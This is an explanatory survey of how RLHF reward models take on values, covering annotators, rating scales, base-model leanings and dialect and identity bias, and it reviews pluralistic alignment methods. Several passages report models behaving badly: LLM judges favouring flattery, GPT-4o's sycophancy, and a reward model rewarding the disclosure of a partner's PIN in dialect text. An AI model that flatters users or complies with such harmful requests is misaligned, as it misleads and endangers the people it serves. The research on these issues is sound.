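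People also weigh their values differently from one situation to another. A person's questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants gave conformity more weight than self-direction on questions of law and social justice, but gave self-direction about three times the weight of conformity on personal life choices. A fixed list of "Japanese values" would not capture these shifts, even if every Japanese participant agreed with the list.

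Even comparisons from the right community may not reveal its values. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons PRISM participants gave in their feedback on conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the participant's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A reward model trained on such choices would learn mostly about helpfulness, whoever the annotators were. Yao and colleagues therefore ask people to name and rank the values behind each answer. Two participants, one Singaporean and one Chinese, both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the first was concerned with accuracy and the second with public safety and social order.

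Even so, Yao and colleagues regard cultural communities as a "necessary intermediate unit" between one universal standard and a separate profile for every user. Collecting enough data on each person is expensive, and many situations depend on what other people expect. Their results fit well with using group information as a starting point that evidence about the individual can revise. Suppose 70% of users in a region prefer a religious condolence. A user's earlier message hints at secular views, and hints of this kind appear in the messages of 90% of users who want the secular reply and 10% of those who want the religious one. The probability that this user wants the religious reply falls to

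(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 21%

A fixed score for the region would still favour the religious condolence, but a reward model that receives the earlier message could learn to rank the secular one higher.

Developers would still have to decide whether to follow the user's own values or those of the community. Yao and colleagues asked participants what they personally valued and what they thought their community expected, and the two sets of answers were similar but not identical. Someone asking how to behave at a grandparent's funeral may want to know what the relatives expect, but may want career advice that ignores those expectations.

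## How particular values enter a reward model

Even a reward model built for a single community would take its values from particular people and decisions. Developers choose which annotators to hire, what instructions to write, which rating scale to use and which language model to start from. Each of these choices can change which responses score highest, and researchers have measured several of the effects.

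### The people who judge

OpenAI was fairly open about who its early annotators were. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, collects the figures for InstructGPT. Of the roughly 40 contractors, 53% came from Southeast Asia and 17% from the United States. About three-quarters were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

A few annotators can also have much of the influence on a reward model, even when many people contribute. For *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, 56 contractors supplied demonstrations and comparisons, but five of them produced about half the data. If those five liked cautious wording, the reward model would have learned to favour it, with little in the data to correct the error.

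Screening narrows the group further. According to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI selected contractors largely by how often they agreed with its researchers when flagging sensitive content and ranking responses. This removes careless applicants, but also some careful ones who see things differently. Suppose applicants are split evenly between two moral outlooks that lead to different answers on two of ten test questions. Applicants who share the researchers' outlook match the researchers' answer 90% of the time on every question. The others match it 90% of the time on eight questions and never on the other two. If applicants need at least eight matches to pass, 93% of the first group pass but only 43% of the second, so 68% of those who pass share the researchers' outlook.

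The annotators OpenAI screened agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group through the same agencies without screening them, and used none of their work for training. That group agreed more often, 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not produce a team that thought alike. The screened team may still have leaned towards the researchers' views, because an agreement rate doesn't measure which views people share.

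Annotators may not record their own values. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) argues from earlier research on data work that annotators have an incentive to give the ratings they expect their mostly American or Western employers to want. It also cites reporting that some underpaid crowdworkers use a language model to do the task, in which case some of the recorded preferences come from another model.

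Outsiders now have less information to check any of this. *Decoding Alignment* found no comparable details about annotators for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave 13 companies scores out of 100 for what they disclose, including the instructions they give to data workers. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average may have fallen partly because the questions and the set of companies changed, and the index covers much more than annotation. But IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, so companies can evidently choose to disclose a great deal.

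### Instructions, scales and disagreement

Annotators need some idea of what "better" means. In an early paper on training a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic researchers left both words undefined and wrote that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit", as Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out. Neither this approach nor giving detailed instructions is neutral, since leaving the words open put more of the annotators' values into the data and detailed instructions would have put in more of the developer's.

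Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared the effect of who rates responses with the effect of how researchers process the ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five responses to prompts about gender and rated each one, on a five-point scale, for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a model without safety training, which the researchers sometimes told to answer as a particular kind of person, such as someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

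Some of the differences were related to participants' gender, politics or race. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression that models the odds of giving a higher rating, so they probably describe changes in odds. If 40% of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds would mean that about 35% of comparable men did.

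The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimisation rather than a separate reward model, and scored the results with GPT-4o-mini. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 (about five percentage points) higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings. The gap between models trained on White and Black participants' ratings was 0.046. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's.

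The experiment can't show that some groups give better feedback. Stricter ratings may simply change a model more. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of emotional awareness may also be closer to those of liberal and White participants. The researchers found that it agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' own backgrounds may have influenced their judgments too.

How the researchers prepared the ratings often mattered more than whose ratings they used. The table shows how far toxicity scores fell compared with models without fine-tuning.

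| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All ratings, five-point scale | −0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| All ratings, reduced to three points | −0.225 |
| All ratings, reduced to two points | −0.198 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than keeping only the majority's rating. Ali and colleagues take this as evidence that disagreement is a useful signal. But averaging worked almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it removes information about disagreement: ratings of 1 and 5 produce the same 3 as two ratings of 3. The benefit may therefore have come from information about how toxic people found a response, which a majority vote discards. The amount of data also differed, because requiring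 full agreement discards about 85% of the responses and the two-point scale leaves out every neutral rating.

The choice of training method also had a large effect. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, direct preference optimisation cut toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning method that works from numerical rewards, cut it by 0.020. Such choices look purely technical, so a developer could make them without noticing that they change how much toxicity the model produces.

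### The base model

Developers build a reward model from a language model, called the base model, which they usually choose for its performance. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that this choice also affects which values the reward model favours.

One-word answers are few enough that researchers can test them all. They give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", record its score for each token in its vocabulary as the answer, and rank the tokens from best to worst. In a 2025 study of ten leading open reward models, researchers using this method found that the choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how the models' rankings differed. One developer had used the same comparisons to train a reward model based on Google's Gemma and another based on Meta's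 Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

The 2026 study tested the same ten reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, with 54 prompts. Half the prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in varied wording. Scoring every token for every prompt would have taken too much computing, so the main test used words from existing dictionaries in which psychologists had grouped words by theme. One dictionary separates agency words, which concern individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), from communion words, which concern relationships ("love", "family", "friendship").

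In response to the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a moderate effect with a lot of overlap. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models. So even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words in their top ten, and they favored agency only relative to the Gemma-based models.

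The prompts about the worst thing help rule out the possibility that Llama-based models simply score agency words highly as answers to any question. On these prompts the pattern reversed, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher than Llama-based models did. A second dictionary, of moral vocabulary, gave less clear results. The pattern reversed as expected for words about care, but not for words about authority, loyalty and sanctity. For those three themes, the differences may reflect a model's tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

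Christian and colleagues traced the main difference back to the base models. The probabilities that Llama and Gemma assign to the same words show the same split, both before and after the models' developers trained them to follow instructions. The researchers also treated Llama as if it were a version of Gemma that someone had trained with RLHF, and asked what reward would have produced the change. The formula behind direct preference optimisation gives the answer as a logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. But that ratio can be enormous for tokens that neither model would ever produce, so they weighted it:

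score = ½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for a token and q is Llama's. If a nonsense token has a probability of one in a trillion in Llama and one in a billion in Gemma, the unweighted logarithm is 6.9, far more than the 1.6 for a word that goes from 10% to 50%. With the weights, the word scores 0.48 and the nonsense token almost zero. To check the measure, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure ranked all ten highest.

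In a comparison of Llama and Gemma, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The strongest evidence that reward models inherit the difference comes from a controlled experiment. The researchers trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models on agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors", while the Llama-based model came to favour "marriages" and "families"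 more. In runs with different amounts of data, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to largely remove the difference.

Even training on many comparisons did not always remove the differences between reward models built on different base models. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen favoured communion more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after about 100,000 comparisons. Another team's published pair of reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, still had a large gap after more than 630,000. That team had used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings.

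The base model's ranking of freedom and love probably persists because few comparisons bear on it. Most pairs of responses differ in accuracy, clarity or tone, so training on them leaves the ranking in place.

The KL penalty may not correct this, because if developers build both the policy and the reward model from Gemma, the policy's starting probabilities and the reward model's scores are biased in the same direction.

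It is less certain how much of this reaches a finished chatbot. Christian and colleagues measured scores for single words, but people rarely ask a chatbot to name the greatest thing ever in one word. They report similar patterns in longer answers that they found by an automated search in their 2025 study, but they call this evidence preliminary. The controlled experiments covered two dimensions of value and three model families, all at 2 or 3 billion parameters. A base model's leanings could be much stronger or weaker on untested questions.

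### Length, jargon, dialect and identity

Reward models also pick up preferences that nobody would call values. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of responses: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature while keeping the rest of the content about the same. They then compared the choices of four open reward models with the majority choice of three people, on 100 pairs for each feature.

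Across the four reward models and three general language models acting as judges, the model's choice conflicted with the human majority in 39% of cases. For the reward models, the rate exceeded 50% on jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% on lists, because people liked lists too. People picked the flattering response about half the time, and the reward models did so at a similar rate, but the general language models picked it 75% to 85% of the time. A developer who replaced human annotators with a general language model could therefore add flattery that people had not asked for.

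The training data is part of the cause. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons used to train these reward models, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two had it. This preference is slight, and the annotators may have liked those responses for other reasons, such as expertise. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a 54.4% rate corresponds to a bonus of about 0.18. If two responses are otherwise equal, even a bonus that small determines which one scores higher every time, so how often a reward model prefers responses with a habit can greatly exaggerate the habit's weight in the score. Still, at a training strength of 10, the bonus makes jargon almost six times as likely as in the starting model.

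Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the problem by adding training pairs in which the rejected response had the exaggerated habit. Conflicts with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of them remained. Overall accuracy on a standard benchmark held up.

Dialect can affect scores too. *Rejected Dialects* used rule-based software to translate 1,843 benchmark prompts, along with their preferred and rejected responses, into African American Language. All 17 reward models in the study picked the preferred response less often after translation. The average drop was four percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. In one case, a reward model correctly favoured a refusal when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured a response that gave the PIN away when the same request left out "is".

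The translations weaken this evidence somewhat. Speakers who had checked some of the software's translations of social media posts rated their naturalness only 3 out of 5, so the reward models' scores may reflect odd text as well as dialect. When the researchers scored 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, slightly more models favoured African American Language than favoured mainstream English. Those texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score, so neither test establishes how they score real conversations. It is also unclear what they should reward, since the paper cites a study in which speakers of African American Language found a chatbot that used it less trustworthy than one using standard English.

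A statement of identity can have an even larger effect. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on legal advice from Reddit, using readers' upvotes as preferences. They compared answers that differed only in their opening words. An answer beginning "I am a woman" scored higher than the same answer without those words 98.8% of the time, and higher than one beginning "I am a man" about 90% of the time. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two different answers cut the reward model's accuracy by 18 percentage points, from a baseline of 79%.

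The direction of the effect depended on the data. With the Reddit comparisons, "I am black" usually beat "I am white". With Anthropic's comparisons of machine-written responses, "I am white" tended to beat "I am black", and omitting the identity statement usually worked at least as well as including either one. A chatbot would rarely begin an answer this way, so the experiment tests sensitivity to these statements rather than measuring discrimination in use. Adding random identity statements to the training data removed most of the effect on accuracy with little downside, and the benefit partly carried over to statements not in the training data.

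Kumar and colleagues attribute the bias mainly to the comparisons, which seems to conflict with the finding that base models have a lasting influence. Their base models had different leanings about race and gender, but after training on the Reddit data, they all favoured much the same groups. The two findings could both hold if comparisons override the base model's leanings on the topics they cover and leave its other leanings unchanged. Each Reddit dataset had only around 10,000 comparisons, yet that was enough to produce similar preferences about identity. After nearly eight times as many general comparisons, reward models built on different base models still differed in their preferences between love and freedom. Nobody has yet tested this explanation directly, for example by varying how many comparisons concern a particular value.

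### What a single number hides

All of these biases could also arise in a reward model that gave separate scores for, say, accuracy, politeness and safety. If annotators read African American Language as rude, the politeness score would reflect their prejudice. *Rejected Dialects* cites earlier research that found this kind of bias in toxicity labels. All three scores would also inherit whatever their shared base model had learned.

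Separate scores would make the bias easier to locate. Suppose a reward model gives 2.6 to a response in one dialect and 2.1 to the same response in another. Someone who objects to the difference can't tell from the single score what caused it. If separate scores were identical for accuracy and safety but 0.5 lower for politeness, that person could ask the developer who judged politeness and under what instructions. The developer could also correct the politeness score or give it less weight without retraining the others.

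Researchers can recover some of this information from a single score. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, took about 160,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset and had GPT-4 Turbo label each text for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and respect for privacy. They then fitted the scores of a small open reward model by

score = prompt effect + Σ (weight of feature × whether the text has it) + error

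Each weight estimates how many points a feature adds when the other features stay the same. Harmlessness added 2.09 points, on a scale from −8.5 to 6.2. Before training on this dataset, the reward model had subtracted 0.85 points for it. The dataset was meant to teach helpfulness and harmlessness, but eloquence still added 0.81 points after training, down from 1.40 before.

In 26% of pairs, the reward model also gave the higher score to the response that annotators had rejected. Some of the annotators' choices in these pairs were doubtful. Where the reward model disagreed with the annotators both before and after training on the dataset, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotators only 34% of the time. But GPT-4 Turbo may make the same mistakes as the reward model, so its choices don't show whether the annotators or the reward model were right.

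This kind of analysis finds only the features that someone thought to list. Researchers detected the effect of dialect because they suspected a problem and compared texts that differed only in dialect. The analysis also requires access to the reward model. The models in all of these studies were open, so anyone could score millions of texts with them. If a company keeps its reward model private, splitting the score into parts would help its own staff but give users nothing to examine.

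### "Helpful, harmless, honest"

Many developers say they aim to train models that are helpful, harmless and honest. The Anthropic researchers who introduced this formula in 2021 chose it because the words were "simple and memorable" and seemed to cover most of what people want. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues argue that the formula hides value choices behind words that nobody could object to. They also argue that RLHF adds what they call ethical opacity, because the public rarely learns who supplied the judgements or how those people understood the words.

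Their examples show how much room the words leave for interpretation. If a chatbot refuses to tell a story about a transgender person, one annotator may judge the refusal harmless, while another may judge it harmful because it treats the subject as shameful. Helpfulness often comes to mean doing what the user asked, although a good adviser sometimes questions the request. They also object that annotators choose the less harmful of two responses, even though both could be bad.

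One reply is that any useful assistant requires such choices. If developers don't decide whether a chatbot should explain how to pick a lock, the decision is left to annotators or the base model. The paper that proposed the formula acknowledges this, calling the criteria "at least somewhat subjective" and stating that whoever deploys a system must take responsibility for how alignment is defined. Companies can also publish their choices, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in long documents on how their models should behave.

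This answers the charge that the choices are illegitimate simply because someone made them. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues themselves want democratic institutions to have a larger role, which would change who makes the choices, but someone would still have to make them. The reply is weaker against the charge of opacity, because a published document sets out what a company intends, while the score depends on what annotators did with their instructions, how the company combined their answers and which base model it used. A company could publish a rule that its chatbot must treat all dialects with equal respect and still train it against a reward model that deducts half a point for one of them. To find that out, outsiders would need to see the reward model's test results or run the tests themselves.

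## Alternatives to a single score, and what they leave unsolved

Researchers have proposed several ways to train language models without combining every judgement into one score. Some keep separate scores for different qualities, groups or users, some use the votes directly, and others replace annotators with written principles. All of them recover information that a single score loses, but someone must still decide which response the model should give when people want different ones.

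### Separate scores for separate qualities

A developer can ask annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately, and train a reward model to score each. Shapira, Xiong and Singh point out that people find it easier to compare responses on one quality than on all of them at once (*Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a summary of work at Carnegie Mellon University).

Training still requires an overall judgment of each response. Suppose someone asks how to stop taking sleeping pills. Response A gives a detailed plan and scores 9 for helpfulness and 4 for safety. Response B gives general advice, suggests seeing a doctor, and scores 5 for helpfulness and 7 for safety.

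| Weights | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% helpfulness, 40% safety | 7.0 | 5.8 |
| 30% helpfulness, 70% safety | 5.5 | 6.4 |

A wins whenever helpfulness has a weight above 3/7, or about 43%. The developer can't determine from the annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety whether the weight should be above or below that threshold.

Even equal weights favor some qualities over others. The gap between two responses' Bradley–Terry scores reflects how far annotators agree on which is better, so a quality they agree about more often has more influence on the total, even if it matters less.

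The developer also has to choose a formula. Shapira and colleagues study a family of averages called weighted p-means,

M = (Σ wᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

where sᵢ is the score for quality i and wᵢ its weight. With p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted average. Lower values of p give more influence to a response's worst scores, and in the limit only the lowest score counts. With equal weights, A wins on the ordinary average, by 6.5 to 6, and B wins on the lowest score, by 5 to 4.

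Shapira and colleagues show that developers can learn the weights from people's choices, but developers must then decide whose choices to use. They also propose training a small portfolio of policies so that, for any formula in a wide range, at least one policy is close to the best. Decision-makers can then compare real policies before committing to a formula, but they still have to pick one, and the weights matter a great deal in practice. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward signals and blamed the model's flattery partly on a change in the balance between them.

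### A reward model for each group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group of annotators and then look for the policy that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

At each step, the algorithm finds the group that is doing worst and improves the policy for that group. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. The algorithm forms them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refitting each model to its annotators, and repeating.

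The paper supports this with an impossibility result about a single reward. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that chooses response A 90% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that chooses it 10% of the time. Together, the annotators choose A 74% of the time, which is 16 percentage points from the majority's rate and 64 from the minority's. Chakraborty and colleagues state a general lower limit on this mismatch for any given group. The limit grows with the differences between groups and with the size of the other groups.

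The limit is correct for two groups but can fail for three. If three groups of equal size choose A 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, the pooled figure is 50%, which matches the middle group's rate exactly. The theorem still implies that this group must lose out, because it adds up the sizes of the group's differences from the other two, even though those differences are in opposite directions and cancel out.

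The result also shows less about single scores than its name suggests. If one group wants brief answers and another wants long ones, no single policy is best for both, however it was trained. This limit also applies to the policy that MaxMin-RLHF trains.

In the larger of two experiments, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with opposed preferences. When the groups were equal in size, a single reward model predicted their choices 67% and 70% of the time. When one group was ten times as large as the other, accuracy was 72% for the large group and 42% for the small one, below the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then trained policies from a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 compared their responses with the original model's on 50 prompts. The table gives the policies' win rates, judged by the preferences of the group that was the minority in the 10:1 data.

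| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 data | Single reward, equal data | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.1% | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| Second | 46.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| Third | 45.0% | 52.6% | 55.6% |

The other group did about as well as before. Chakraborty and colleagues report a gain of over 33% for minorities, a relative rise from 45.1% to 60.0% in the first row. But MaxMin-RLHF appears to have learned from equal groups, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. Measured against that column, the gains are two to eight points, and 50 prompts are too few to measure such differences reliably.

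*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tests what happens when the minority is small. If a group supplies 1% of the comparisons, its reward model is trained on 1% of the data, so the scores are unreliable and maximising them does the group little good. The paper's method instead learns a shared set of features from everyone's comparisons and uses each group's own comparisons only to learn how to weight them. It was tested on film reviews, where both groups liked brevity and the minority also wanted a positive tone, and on maths problems, where both wanted correct answers and the minority also wanted long explanations. Formulas and classifiers stood in for the annotators. The table shows how well the trained policies served the minority.

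| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Maths: MaxMin | Maths: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.808 and 0.415. Sharing features helped most when the minority was very small. On the maths task, separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%, presumably because the minority then had enough data of its own. Mukherjee and colleagues also claim to prove that the error for every group shrinks as the whole dataset grows. This requires a further condition on group size, because other groups' data can't show how a group with no comparisons would weigh the features.

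A deeper problem with both methods is that they compare rewards between groups. Suppose group 1 scores a warm reply 1 and a brief reply 0, while group 2 scores them 0 and 1. Ignoring the KL penalty, the MaxMin rule gives each reply half the time. Adding 0.5 to both of group 1's scores doesn't change the choices the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, but it makes group 1 look better off, so the rule cuts the warm reply to 25%. People's choices between replies therefore can't establish which group is worst off, and the answer depends on a convention about where to put zero on each group's scale.

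With a KL penalty, ordinary RLHF would produce the same policy as MaxMin if its single score were a certain weighted sum of the groups' scores, by a standard theorem about maximising a minimum. The MaxMin rule is therefore a way of choosing the groups' weights.

### Rewards for individual users

Personalisation goes further by giving each user their own reward function. Methods such as *LoRe* make this practical because they need only a handful of choices from each user. It restores the differences between users that pooling removes, and it suits matters such as tone and length, where one person's preference doesn't affect anyone else.

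In their survey, Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. A user who prefers articles from one side of a dispute would see more of them. The user's choices among those articles would then give the reward model more evidence of the same preference.

Personalisation could also bring back flattery. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people picked the flattering response about half the time. If half of users chose flattery 80% of the time and the other half 20%, a pooled reward model would give it no bonus, because the two halves cancel out. A personalised model would give it a bonus of 1.39 for the first half, enough to quadruple the odds of a flattering response even at a training strength of 1. The woman who marked praise for her café plan as the better response would get a chatbot that praises her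 plans. Pooling overrides minority tastes, but it can also cancel out some users' weakness for flattery.

Users could state their values instead of leaving a system to infer them from clicks. Kim and colleagues gave language models profiles that listed values and how strongly to express each one. In one of the best results, Microsoft's Phi-4 predicted survey answers related to religion with 57.4% accuracy when given a profile, up from 44.5% without one. But control was uneven, and a strongly requested value tended to dominate the others.

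Most proposals for personalisation limit what users can change. For example, a developer might let users change a chatbot's tone but not its standards of evidence. Those limits apply to everyone, so the developer has to set them for people who disagree about what they should be.

### Learning from votes without scores

Nash learning from human feedback does without a score for each response. A preference model reads two responses and predicts what share of people would prefer the first. Training then treats two policies as players in a game, in which each writes a response to the same prompt and the preferred one wins. The goal is the policy π that does best against its most dangerous opponent π′:

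maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

In practice, the model plays against responses from its own successive versions.

This method can handle circular majority preferences. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C and 70% prefer C to A. No set of scores fits these preferences. The Nash policy gives A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%, and every response wins half its comparisons against that mixture.

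When there is no circle, Nash learning can be harsher on minorities than RLHF. If 51% prefer A to B and there is no KL penalty, the policy always gives A. It would also leave out the student-aid information, since 80% of users prefer not to see it. The preference model keeps more of the pattern of votes than a reward model does, but it still pools everyone's votes, and it doesn't record who cast them. (Its advantage in guaranteed average value comes from the assumption that people with weak preferences choose less consistently.)

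With a KL penalty of weight τ and two responses, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by

exp((p − ½) / τ)

where p is the share of people who prefer A. The top of the fraction can never exceed one half. It is 0.490 when 99% of people prefer A and 0.499 when 99.9% do, so Nash learning hardly distinguishes the two cases. The Bradley–Terry gaps are 4.60 and 6.91. A method that responds so little to the difference may be too weak against a rare but terrible response that nearly everyone rejects.

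In Nash learning, adding exact copies of a response also does not affect the choice between different answers. According to the survey, adding near-copies still can, however close they are to the original.

### Ensembles that reproduce the spread of opinion

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models so that together they match the votes. If 60% of annotators prefer A to B, then reward models with 60% of the total weight should also score A higher. The researchers call an ensemble pairwise calibrated when this holds for every pair, and measure its error by

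average of (ensemble's share − annotators' share)²

Any single reward model does badly by this measure because it fully favors one response in each pair. When people split 60–40 on a pair, it is off by 40 percentage points. Training instead builds an ensemble by adding reward models one at a time, each meant to reduce the remaining error. In experiments, these ensembles had a lower error than the best possible single ranking, and their members differed from one another.

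The paper proves that no fast algorithm can always find a perfect ensemble, even for a single prompt with every vote share known, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. An approximate ensemble can be small. If k annotators are picked at random and each gets a reward model that copies their preferences, the expected squared error is at most 1/(4k), so the typical gap is at most 10 percentage points with 25 reward models and 5 with 100. Each reward model needs its own trained policy, so even 100 would be expensive.

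An ensemble can match the annotators' vote shares without matching the preferences of individual annotators. In the earlier example, annotators split evenly between a warm and a brief reply to each of two prompts. A two-member ensemble fits these votes if one member always prefers warmth and the other always prefers brevity. It fits equally well if one member prefers warmth only on the first prompt and the other only on the second. We can't tell from the votes which pair resembles real people, and the researchers acknowledge that infinitely many mixtures can produce the same vote shares.

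An ensemble may also contain reward models that represent extreme views. Halpern and colleagues propose removing models that disagree with the population far more often than the best available one does, and prove that doing so need not make calibration much worse. But this can also remove minority views. If 84% of people take one side on every pair and 16% take the other, the majority's reward model disagrees with a random annotator 16% of the time and the minority's 84% of the time. A rule that removes any model whose disagreement rate is more than four times the lowest would delete the minority's view, so whoever sets the threshold decides which disagreements are legitimate.

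### Principles, rubrics and automatic checks

Developers can also write down the principles they want a model to follow, as in constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. In the first stage, a language model criticises its own responses and rewrites them to follow the principles, and developers then train it on the rewrites. In the second stage, a language model compares pairs of responses using the principles, and its choices replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

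A rubric breaks the judgement into smaller questions. An AI grader checks the response against each one, and a formula adds up the points. For mathematics and programming, developers often use a program to check the answer, as in the training of OpenAI's o3 described earlier.

The grader's verdict usually becomes one number, because a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a value for how much to raise or lower the probability of each response. A rubric for medical answers might give 3 points for the correct dose, 3 for a warning about interactions, 2 for plain language and 2 for kindness. An answer that lacks only the warning gets 7 points, and so does one that lacks only the dose. Even if the grader wrote a page of reasons, the policy learns only from the 7. Training on rewrites avoids this problem because it needs no score, but it teaches the model one rewritten response and leaves out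 the other possibilities.

Written principles let people argue about the standard again, because they can object to a sentence in a constitution and amend it in a way they can't with a reward model's parameters. But principles conflict. If a user asks about a senator's illness, respect for privacy favours saying little and the public's interest favours saying more. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model in this position to a judge. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that when statutes and precedents don't settle a case, courts have to balance competing interests in light of the circumstances. A judge also gives reasons, and the decision constrains later judges. Caputo argues that alignment needs rules and cases to work together in a similar way, so that worked examples gradually fix what a principle means.

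Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution's principles also come from combining people's views, and that someone must use discretion when the principles conflict. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a reward model that combines the principles can score one response above another that is better according to every principle.

AI graders add errors of their own. Kim and colleagues had several language models rate how strongly texts supported or opposed a value, on a scale from −10 to 10, and compared this with having the models rank texts against each other.

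| | Direct ratings | Rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagreed whether the text supported or opposed the value | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 points | 2.3 points |
| Put two texts in the same order as human labels | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Comparisons were more reliable for machines, much as Christiano and colleagues had found them easier for people. Kim and colleagues then turned the rankings into scores with a formula that extends the Bradley–Terry model to longer lists. They kept a separate score for each value, but they converted comparisons into numbers the same way RLHF does.

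### Three kinds of pluralism

These methods aim at different results. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Sorensen and colleagues, defines three kinds of pluralism for a model:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views that a society finds acceptable.
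- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when someone asks it to.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model's answers match those of a chosen population, so that if 30% of people hold a view, about 30% of its answers express it.

A calibrated ensemble of policies can provide all three kinds of pluralism. The system can show every policy's response, choose the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or pick a policy at random in proportion to its weight. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steerable pluralism.

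Suppose 60% of users want answer A, 40% want B, and the system doesn't know which user is which.

| What the system does | Users who get the answer they want |
|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's answer | 60% |
| Answers at random in proportion to the population | 52% |
| Asks, and follows the reply | 100% |
| Gives both answers | 100%, with more to read |

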